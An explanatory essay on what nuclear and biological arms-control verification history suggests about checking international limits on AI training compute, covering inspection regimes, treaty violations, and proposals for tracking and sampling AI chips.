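# What nuclear and biological arms-control history teaches about verifying AI limits

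## How nuclear agreements were verified, and what inspectors missed

If the United States and China agreed to limit advanced AI, for instance by capping training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), each would want to check the other's compliance rather than take its word. People working on this problem usually borrow from nuclear arms control, where governments have the most practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than fifty years of international checking under over a dozen nuclear agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention, by comparison, has never had inspections.

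Verification means collecting evidence about a party's conduct (monitoring) and judging whether the party complies with an agreement. Much of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own remote sensors, such as satellites and radar. States also declare what they have and where they keep it. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place where a state makes, keeps or destroys the limited items. Most inspections go only to sites the state has declared, but a challenge inspection can go to any suspected location, including undeclared sites.

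Declarations are useful even though a country can lie in them because, as Baker points out, they force a cheat to lie in detail. If Russia declares the number of missiles at each base, a visit to one base can be enough to expose a lie, whereas if it declares only a national total, an inspector would have to know about most of the country's bases to prove the total false.

"Trust, but verify", the phrase people associate with nuclear verification, is a Russian proverb that President Ronald Reagan liked to quote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan (1987), in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, used it again at the White House on 8 December 1987, minutes before the two men signed the treaty, and Gorbachev answered, "You repeat that at every meeting." Reagan then described the treaty's inspection terms, which left very little to trust. He called them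 the most stringent in history, and they included teams of inspectors from each country living on the other's territory.

Writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification, as Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon. In arms control, rival states check each other's weapons under an agreement between them. In nonproliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Writers who want to track training compute inside a country tend to copy the IAEA. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be more like a missile treaty, and missile treaties had to deal with access to a rival's military secrets, which IAEA inspectors mostly avoid.

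### Rival states counting missiles

The first nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow included no inspections. In 1963 the two governments settled for a partial ban on nuclear tests because they could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements. The interim agreement (SALT I) barred both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty capped missile defences. The Soviet government refused inspections for both because it feared espionage, so each side monitored the other from a distance.

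They could do so because the sensors already existed. Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, lists 144 launches in the American Corona series of spy satellites, which returned more than 800,000 photographs. The United States wanted the pictures to assess threats and plan wars, and used them for arms control only later. The 1972 agreements added promises about the sensors. Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, traces the term "national technical means" to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, where it was a polite name for spy satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them, though neither had to change its existing construction practices.

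Negotiators also chose to limit things visible to satellites. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), both governments worried most about a surprise first strike, so they counted the missiles, submarines and bombers that could deliver one and dealt with the warheads only indirectly. Warheads in storage mattered little to these treaties because they could not be used in a surprise attack.

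The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was much harder to check from orbit. It banned every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and some of these travelled on trucks. So the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and the places where they kept them, and then sent people to look. Baseline inspections tested the opening lists. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, and came back to confirm that a site had closed. For the declared sites that remained, each side had an annual quota of short-notice visits, few enough to be bearable for the host, who could not know which site would come next. (Across the INF Treaty and its two successors the yearly quotas ran from 10 to 28.)

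According to Glaser, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* gives the same total of 2,692 and describes the treaty as the superpowers' first agreement to eliminate a whole category of nuclear weapons. The two sides carried out about 850 inspections before the right to inspect expired in 2001.

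Destroying the old missiles would have achieved little if a factory could secretly make new ones. At Votkinsk, in Russia, the Soviet Union was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed, so the Americans had to check that no banned missiles were leaving the same plant. About thirty monitors lived beside the plant but never went inside. Fence sensors, or cameras with motion detectors, covered the perimeter, so anything large enough to be a banned missile had to leave through a few monitored exits, with advance notice. The monitors inspected and measured each load there, and if they still had doubts, they could X-ray it with an industrial machine called CargoScan. Soviet monitors kept a similar watch at Magna, Utah.

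START I, which took effect in 1994, extended this approach to the long-range weapons at the centre of both arsenals. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, and its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. So that inspectors would not have to open every missile, the treaty assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads and multiplied that by the number of missiles. On request, a state also had to open the roofs of the shelters where it kept its truck-mounted missiles and leave the launchers beside them, or halfway out, for the other side's satellites to photograph. By 2009 the two countries had carried out more than 1,100 START inspections, of twelve types. Either government could suspend nearly the whole system if it scattered its forces in a crisis, because neither would let verification make its missiles easier to hit.

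New START, signed in 2010, lowered the ceiling to 1,550 deployed warheads and reduced the types of inspection to two. Type One inspections covered bases with deployed weapons, and Type Two inspections covered places that held only non-deployed ones. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the declared data. The negotiators dropped monitoring at factory gates, which the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought expensive and not very useful. They also dropped the rule that assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile type, and inspectors instead counted the warheads actually on a missile.

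For that count, the host let a foreign inspector stand in front of an opened nuclear missile. The host first put soft covers over the warheads, so the inspector could see how many objects there were without learning much about their shape. Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit, a problem arms controllers call the transparency–security trade-off. The covers worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, which inspectors could check without seeing the design. Hosts also escorted inspectors throughout and examined the inspectors' equipment, while the inspectors could run their own tests to make sure nobody had tampered with it.

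### The missile that broke the INF Treaty

The United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. This was the only time either government accused the other of a serious, secret violation of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a press statement from November 2018, is the fullest public account. US intelligence judged that Russia had begun developing the missile probably by the mid-2000s and had finished a full programme of flight tests by 2015.

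Russia used an exemption in the INF Treaty to hide its tests of the 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a state to fly a missile to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass for lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a truck-launched missile with a banned range.

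According to press reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States first suspected a Russian violation in 2008. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made a public accusation in July 2014, but Russia still deployed the missile in question, apparently in December 2016. By late 2018 Russia had several battalions of the missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* counts four, including one for testing, citing a newspaper report of US intelligence assessments.

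Russia denied violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and did not admit that the 9M729 missile existed until the United States had published its name. It then claimed that the missile's range was under 480 kilometres. The treaty's dispute commission met in 2016 and 2017 but made no progress. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign attachés. American and NATO officials stayed away, and US officials objected that seeing the canister could not establish the missile's range. Russia had its own complaints, chiefly that American launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. All the NATO allies sided with the United States on the 9M729. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

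Detection worked better than the INF treaty's end suggests. Inspections had stopped in 2001, so the discovery must have come from satellites, radar and other intelligence, and the Americans were confident enough to accuse Russia more than two years before the first deployment. Baker tentatively calls American monitoring adequate. But if the dates are right, development may have gone unnoticed for several years. Once the United States knew, it had no way to make Russia stop other than giving up the treaty.

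### New START runs out

New START's inspections stopped years before its limits expired. The United States and Russia paused visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the failure to extend it mainly on Russia's war in Ukraine and on American worries that China's build-up had left the US arsenal too small. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) gives a Russian version, in which Moscow offered to keep the limits but Washington preferred to hold out for a better deal that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian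 and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement laid out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

The United States and Russia can now monitor each other's nuclear forces roughly as they could in 1972, though with better satellite images. Each can still photograph the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but New START's ban on interfering with the satellites ended with the treaty. Neither can send inspectors to count the warheads on a missile. There is some evidence of how much the loss of inspections weakens verification. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions of its own and relied on those of START I, and US intelligence concluded at the time that it could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I ended.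 Nuclear tests can still be detected by an international network, planned at some 300 stations, which operates even though the comprehensive test ban it serves has never entered into force. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

IAEA safeguards are the agency's checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The agency tracks uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track. Verification is difficult because the civilian industry is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted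 and prohibited uses. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can, after some rearrangement, enrich it for a weapon.

A state declares its nuclear facilities and their layouts. Operators keep accounts of the material that enters, leaves and stays, and the state passes these to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with what is in the building. They count and weigh containers, hold radiation detectors against them and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show tampering. If nobody has opened a sealed store, the last count is still valid.

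Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so the International Atomic Energy Agency works to explicit goals. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

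Random sampling makes that practical. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kilograms of plutonium, and a thief needs 8 kilograms. The thief could empty four cans. An inspector would have to check 87 cans for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four, but a quick weighing would be enough because an empty can is easy to spot. The thief could instead take 80 grams from each of 100 cans. A random check of four cans would then have about a 94 per cent chance of including one that is short, but the inspector would need an instrument sensitive enough to detect a 4 per cent loss. The IAEA therefore combines rough measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

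Some critics say the IAEA's goals are too lax. They argue that a competent designer could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of the material the IAEA assumes is needed, and that modern enrichment is too fast for the old inspection intervals. Iraq exposed a more serious weakness in the inspections.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, Iraq belonged to the treaty and had safeguards in force, yet it came close to building nuclear weapons in facilities it had never declared. Inspectors could have balanced the nuclear material accounts at every declared site without finding the undeclared ones. In practice, the standard safeguards agreement covered declared material in declared places, and it gave the agency very little power to look elsewhere.

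Experts give several reasons why negotiators in the early 1970s left this gap, though Baker warns that they offer little evidence. The negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They also doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle on their own. Many governments saw inspections as a threat to their sovereignty, and would then have rejected even the unannounced visits that are now routine. Iraq used the gap, and so did Iran, Libya and Syria, which built secret facilities while under standard safeguards without the IAEA noticing.

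The response was the Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a 1997 model that widens the IAEA's access to look for undeclared nuclear activity. A state that adopts it must report much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, usually by wiping a cloth over a surface and testing the cloth for stray particles of uranium or plutonium. A state can still say that it cannot provide access to a location, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means. The protocol is also voluntary, and many of the treaty's non-nuclear members had not adopted it by the time Baker wrote, though over half had.

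Even when inspectors have the right to swab any building, they need some idea of where to look, and for that the IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites and monitor the trade in nuclear equipment. The IAEA does its own analysis, but Baker finds nothing in its published procedures that would reliably turn up secret sites without such help. Governments don't have to share what they know, and those that do may have their own motives. The IAEA adds credibility, because other states will believe a laboratory result from international inspectors more readily than an accusation from the United States or Israel. In Iran, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which they had heard about from other states, and found man-made uranium particles at all of them.

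### How far the record can be trusted

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, which are safeguards backed by the Additional Protocol, the inspection treaties from INF onwards, and the test-detection network. Even under the older safeguards, no state is known to have tried to take a bomb's worth of material from a safeguarded site. Accounting for nuclear material may have deterred states from trying, but it is equally possible that those wanting a bomb had an easier route. Four countries built secret facilities, which suggests that at least some of them considered that route easier.

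These findings cover only known violations, so a state that hid its violation successfully would not appear in them. Baker doubts that there are many such cases, because states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know about the weapons, and because new governments sometimes reveal what old ones hid. This argument is fairly persuasive for finished arsenals, but less so for smaller violations, such as a few dozen missiles over a limit, which a government would have no reason to advertise.

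The strongest verification systems have also been tested by very few cheats. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep a long-range arsenal far above the agreed ceilings, so nobody knows how quickly inspectors would have caught such an attempt. The Additional Protocol has been used on only one suspected weapons programme, Iran's. In 2023 the IAEA still could not establish what had happened at the three sites, even though it had found the uranium particles.

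## Baker's argument that AI chips could be counted like missiles and uranium

Several researchers had compared AI with nuclear weapons before 2023, but Baker found none who had looked closely at verification. Baker wrote the report as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though the company does not necessarily share its views. The report covers only the training of AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and only hardware-based verification, which checks compliance through features of those chips. Baker reaches a conclusion of "qualified optimism", arguing that with certain preparations the main difficulties would be no worse than ones governments have already managed in nuclear arms control.

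A difficulty counts as "managed" here if a nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater one, and governments adopted the system anyway and found that it worked. Baker reviewed the objections negotiators had raised to nuclear inspections and identified secrecy, cost and legal barriers as the most likely to cause problems for an AI treaty.

A state would have to reveal where its AI chips are and let inspectors near them, which could expose secrets. But states have already declared their nuclear plants and even their missile bases, and have accepted cameras and inspectors close to secret centrifuge designs. Nuclear inspectors never had to find out what a computer had been doing, however, so Baker's argument depends on someone developing a private, secure and affordable way to check what a chip has computed. If that happens, Baker estimates, the inspections would cost roughly what governments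 already accept for nuclear safeguards.

Baker recommends setting up a limited AI verification system soon, with powers that are easy to extend, because legal barriers can slow later expansion. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors, then all of a state's declared facilities, and undeclared ones only after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered. The agency could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, but each state had to ratify wider access, which took years longer.

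The precedents are good evidence that governments will put up with inspectors near their secrets, but they provide no evidence that anyone can build the private chip check that most of the argument depends on.

Baker concedes other differences. AI training leaves nothing like the stray uranium particles that IAEA inspectors swab for. Nuclear negotiators had also seen what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative in 2023. But AI verification is easier in one respect, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, whereas uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread across the world.

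### How a chip could show what it had done

For the private chip check, Baker relied on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to monitor the chips that train large models. (Chinchilla is a language model.) A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly. During training, each chip holds some of the weights in its memory. Under the proposal, the chip's built-in software would copy those weights at random moments. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would keep a hash, a short code that in practice only that copy could produce.

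An inspector would later read the hash and ask for the record of the training run behind it, including the data and settings. The two sides would then test the record together on a system that hides the record's contents from the inspector. If the record is genuine, rerunning parts of the training should give nearly the same weights, and the record will show whether the run broke a rule.

An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in software, but usually only by damaging the chip. Inspectors would therefore also check a sample of chips for damage, perhaps at a neutral site so that no foreigner enters the data centre.

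Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. Nobody had shown that inspectors could reliably spot a faked training record. The same chips run other heavy computing, such as climate models, and some would have to be exempt until inspectors can tell such work from AI training.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Inspectors also need to know which chips exist. As an illustration rather than a recommendation, Baker sketches a system of chip accounts in which every advanced AI chip would carry a unique identifier, as New START missiles did, and states would report each chip's location.

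At the factory, instruments on the machines would count the chips produced, and monitors at the exits would look for unreported shipments, as American monitors looked for missiles at Votkinsk. Inspectors would compare the building with its declared layout, as the IAEA does, to check for hidden rooms containing more machines. To detect factories built entirely in secret, Baker suggests using satellites, challenge inspections and monitoring of chip-making equipment sales. The 2015 nuclear deal similarly required Iran to get United Nations approval for many nuclear-related imports.

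Cameras and GPS trackers would follow the chips to a data centre. Inspectors there would choose chip identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. An operator might claim that a missing chip had just been shipped out, so each site would have to hold its chips for a minimum period, a rule adapted from IAEA practice. Inspectors would also count the chips in the server rooms, to catch extra ones, and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips during the visit. When chips wore out, inspectors would watch their destruction, as was done with INF missiles, or the owner could store them until they were obsolete.

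Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering, and tentatively rates the system highly reliable. Baker bases part of that confidence on the nuclear record, which has had little testing.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

For a large violation, inspectors need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a state declares N chips and has used M of them to break the rules. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − M/N, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − M/N) multiplied by itself n times. For a chance p of catching at least one bad chip, the number of checks is

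n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Baker adapted this from a longer equation of Shavit's, which also allows for the chance that a chip saved no copy of its weights during the period. With p at 90 per cent, it gives:

| Declared chips (N) | Chips breaking the rules (M) | Checks needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 10,000 | about 576,000 |
| 2.5 billion | 100,000 | about 58,000 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | about 4,600 |
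| 10 million | 10,000 | about 2,300 |
| 20 million | 16 | about 2.9 million |

The number of checks needed in each round depends only on the ratio of M to N. Baker assumes that a violation takes a year, so one round of checks a year is enough. A violator could finish in two months by using six times as many chips. Inspectors would then need six rounds a year, but each round would need only about a sixth as many checks, so the yearly total would stay about the same.

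The top two rows use Baker's own assumptions, with the total set deliberately high. The IAEA verified 25,000 seals a year around 2020 and, by Baker's estimate, counted some 140,000 other items. The larger of Baker's two figures is only about three and a half times that. The IAEA also made about 2,900 inspections a year, while the world had perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centres. Baker estimates that interruptions from inspections reduce world economic output by 0.002 per cent for nuclear and 0.006 per cent for AI. The AI figure errs on the high side because it assumes, unrealistically, that AI chips produce everything in the world economy. Baker calls these calculations extremely rough.

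So far there are far fewer AI chips than Baker assumed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world total at 20.2 million, less than a hundredth of 2.5 billion, using counts by the research group Epoch AI. But a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) projects that the total will double roughly every nine months, and at that pace it would pass 2.5 billion in a little over five years. Baker argues that growth on this scale would make the world economy so much larger that inspections would still be affordable.

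Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch any training run of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors at the time. On the same assumptions, today's 20 million chips would require about 460. Larger runs are much easier to catch because they use more chips. By Shavit's equation, catching a run about 1,300 times as large among 10 million chips would take only 58 checks a year.

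The cost comparison is weaker if a treaty covers small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about 10,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power). The IAEA does enough inspections each year to visit all of those at least twice. But the same estimate puts the number of data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, covers even smaller sites, including any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. As the last row of the table shows, random checks would have almost no chance of finding misuse among so many clusters. The treaty would instead gather AI chips into facilities under continuous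 monitoring.

### Chips missing from the list

Random checks also can't detect undeclared chips, however many inspectors there are, because inspectors choose chips from the declared list. If a state declares 10 million chips and hides 100,000, inspectors could examine all 10 million and find nothing wrong. Iraq's secret nuclear facilities were missing from the IAEA's accounts in the same way.

The best answer is to track chips from the moment they are made. This is more practical for chips than for uranium because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, one company (TSMC) makes almost all the most advanced processors, one (ASML) makes the lithography machines they require, and three make the high-bandwidth memory. If every new chip were recorded, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the treaty.

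That search could still be difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish who is using it, since most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

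Satellites can find the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips it tracks would together draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs only about 10 megawatts, though its cooling equipment is still unusual for a building its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could not be ruled out if a state tried hard to hide them.

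The weakest point of a treaty signed today would therefore be its opening inventory. This weakness would partly fade with time. If production keeps doubling the world's stock every nine months, today's chips will make up about a sixteenth of the total in three years, and a hidden cluster would fall far behind the largest declared ones. But it could still do everything it could on the day of signing, and more as algorithms improved. If the treaty slowed chip production, the hidden cluster would also fall behind more slowly.

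### Whether the chip checks can be built

Two years after the nuclear study, Baker returned to the technical problem with four co-authors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, no longer rely mainly on features inside the chip. They describe six layers of verification, each meant to be able to verify compliance without the others:

- security features in the chips
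- network taps that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Features inside the chip could reveal the most about what it is computing, but they have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. Owners often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

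Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, because inspectors could add them to existing chips and buy them from suppliers they trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, outlines a similar scheme, with special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. But a tap that captures all the traffic between chips would require redesigning the equipment around them. Precise power measurements might need a sensor for every chip, and a small undeclared job could still go undetected within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues conclude that a state could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

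The layers that depend on people could start much sooner. Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and keeping that many people quiet is hard. But a government could use a small, carefully vetted team, and AI that automates engineering would make the team even smaller.

So no version of the private chip check that Baker called for in 2023 could yet stop a determined state. With six layers, though, one bad chip design would not cause a treaty to fail.

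### Whether training compute is the right thing to count

All of this assumes that controlling large amounts of computing means controlling advanced AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the usual case that frontier models cannot be built without huge computing resources and that activity on that scale is detectable. It adds that the computing used to train these models has doubled about every six months for a decade.

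As algorithms improve, developers need less computing to reach a given ability, so a fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year. If governments lower the cap, they have to inspect more sites, including smaller ones. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot hold back a particular ability for ever. They would use it to supervise the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable ones. Limits on chip production, or on large experiments with new algorithms, could give governments more time, but with considerable drawbacks.

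Developers can also split a training run across many small sites that don't look like major data centres. This is a serious problem for satellite monitoring but much less so for chip accounts, which track chips rather than buildings. Baker and colleagues count all the chips under one controller as a single cluster, wherever they are. Their approach would fail if developers could train frontier models on ordinary consumer processors, which the accounts leave out. Shavit thought in 2023 that this would be too inefficient for the largest runs, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to become easier with training methods that need less communication between chips.

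Computing used after the original training run is harder to deal with. A developer can make a finished model more capable, without breaking a cap on the original run, by training it further or letting it compute for longer before it answers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit on further training, a tenth of its limit for new models. To address the longer computing, Baker and colleagues extend verification to the large-scale use of models, which inspectors could check by rerunning a sample of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, lists another option, modifying chips so that they can run models but not train them. That would stop new training but would not limit how long a model computes before it answers.

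None of these measures reliably covers a model running on a few chips, and Baker and colleagues are not sure that a frontier model must run on many chips to be dangerous. Once someone has trained a model, they can copy its weights without leaving a trace. Chip accounts are therefore much better suited to limiting the creation of new frontier models than to controlling existing ones.

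## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapons but gave no one the right to inspect. Satellites could not detect these weapons, though they could photograph the missile launchers limited by SALT I, which the two countries signed the following month. By the time the convention took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union was secretly building what became the largest biological weapons programme in history.

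### What the convention prohibits

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment designed to spread them. (The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.)

The convention's definition of a biological weapon depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the convention names no forbidden germs and sets no maximum amounts. This lets it cover weapons that nobody had thought of in 1972. Zakaria and Naik (2025) consider lists of dangerous germs inadequate today, because researchers can turn a seemingly harmless organism into a deadly one (*Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*).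 But a purpose is much harder to check than a number. New START inspectors could compare the number of warheads on a missile with a declared figure, whereas someone who finds a tank of anthrax still has to work out what it is for.

A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI. The Council can order an investigation, but its five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can each veto one. No government used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China supported Russia's request for an investigation, and the Council rejected it.

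The United States could accept so weak a treaty because it gave up almost nothing by signing. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought them too slow and unpredictable to be much use militarily, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The advisers also worried that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Officials doubted that inspections could work in any case. Brewing equipment can be used to produce biological weapons, and Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts at control.

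The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors in the biological weapons talks, as it did in the missile talks. Britain's 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1971 left all complaints to the Security Council.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others persuaded its leaders that genetic engineering could produce better ones, and in 1973 the government set up Biopreparat. Officially it was a civilian enterprise that developed medicines and vaccines, and it did make some, but its institutes also worked on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000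 people. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production.

The armed forces had their own laboratories, including one in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from it and drifted over the southern part of the city, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

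Reports of the outbreak reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow to explain. From 1984 it publicly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological programme, but it could not prove this to others. Washington had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", in South-East Asia. Researchers found bee droppings in samples of it, and many scientists came to doubt American claims about biological warfare. The Soviet explanation that tainted meat was to blame convinced some experts, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present it.

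People inside the programme provided the proof. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the organisation's real work. The British and American governments raised this with Gorbachev privately, partly to avoid weakening a leader they were negotiating with on much else. In January 1991 the Soviet government let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had cleaned up and gave evasive answers, but what the visitors saw, including a chamber for testing explosive devices, convinced them that Pasechnik had told the truth.

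Alibek helped manage that visit and joined a return visit to American sites in December 1991, where he found no sign of an active weapons programme. He then left Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, bringing a much fuller account of the Soviet programme.

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. In 1992 he admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, ordered the work to stop and publicly blamed the military for the outbreak. Outside scientists could then investigate. In 1994 a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, showed that most of the victims had been living or working in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Livestock had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

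In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open biological sites to one another, an arrangement known as the Trilateral process. They exchanged visits to non-military sites in 1993 and 1994. Russia wanted equal access to Western sites, and its inspectors visited plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on rules for military laboratories, and the process had ended by the mid-1990s. Outsiders have still not inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

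### Whether inspections would have prevented the cheating

The lack of inspections surely made it easier for the Soviet Union to cheat, since a programme with tens of thousands of staff would have been much riskier if foreigners could have visited its sites. But it does not fully explain the cheating, because Soviet leaders had wanted these weapons for decades. They were also refusing inspections of every kind in 1972, so if the United States had insisted on them, there would probably have been no convention.

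Suspicion of the Americans may also have contributed. Alibek recalled that Soviet officials told their scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, and many believed it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that an American deception operation had fed Moscow false hints of such a programme. Apart from any role in catching cheats, inspections might have eased this suspicion, since Alibek changed his mind only after visiting American sites. It is unclear how much the belief mattered to the men who approved the Soviet programme, since they had strong military and bureaucratic reasons to want it anyway.

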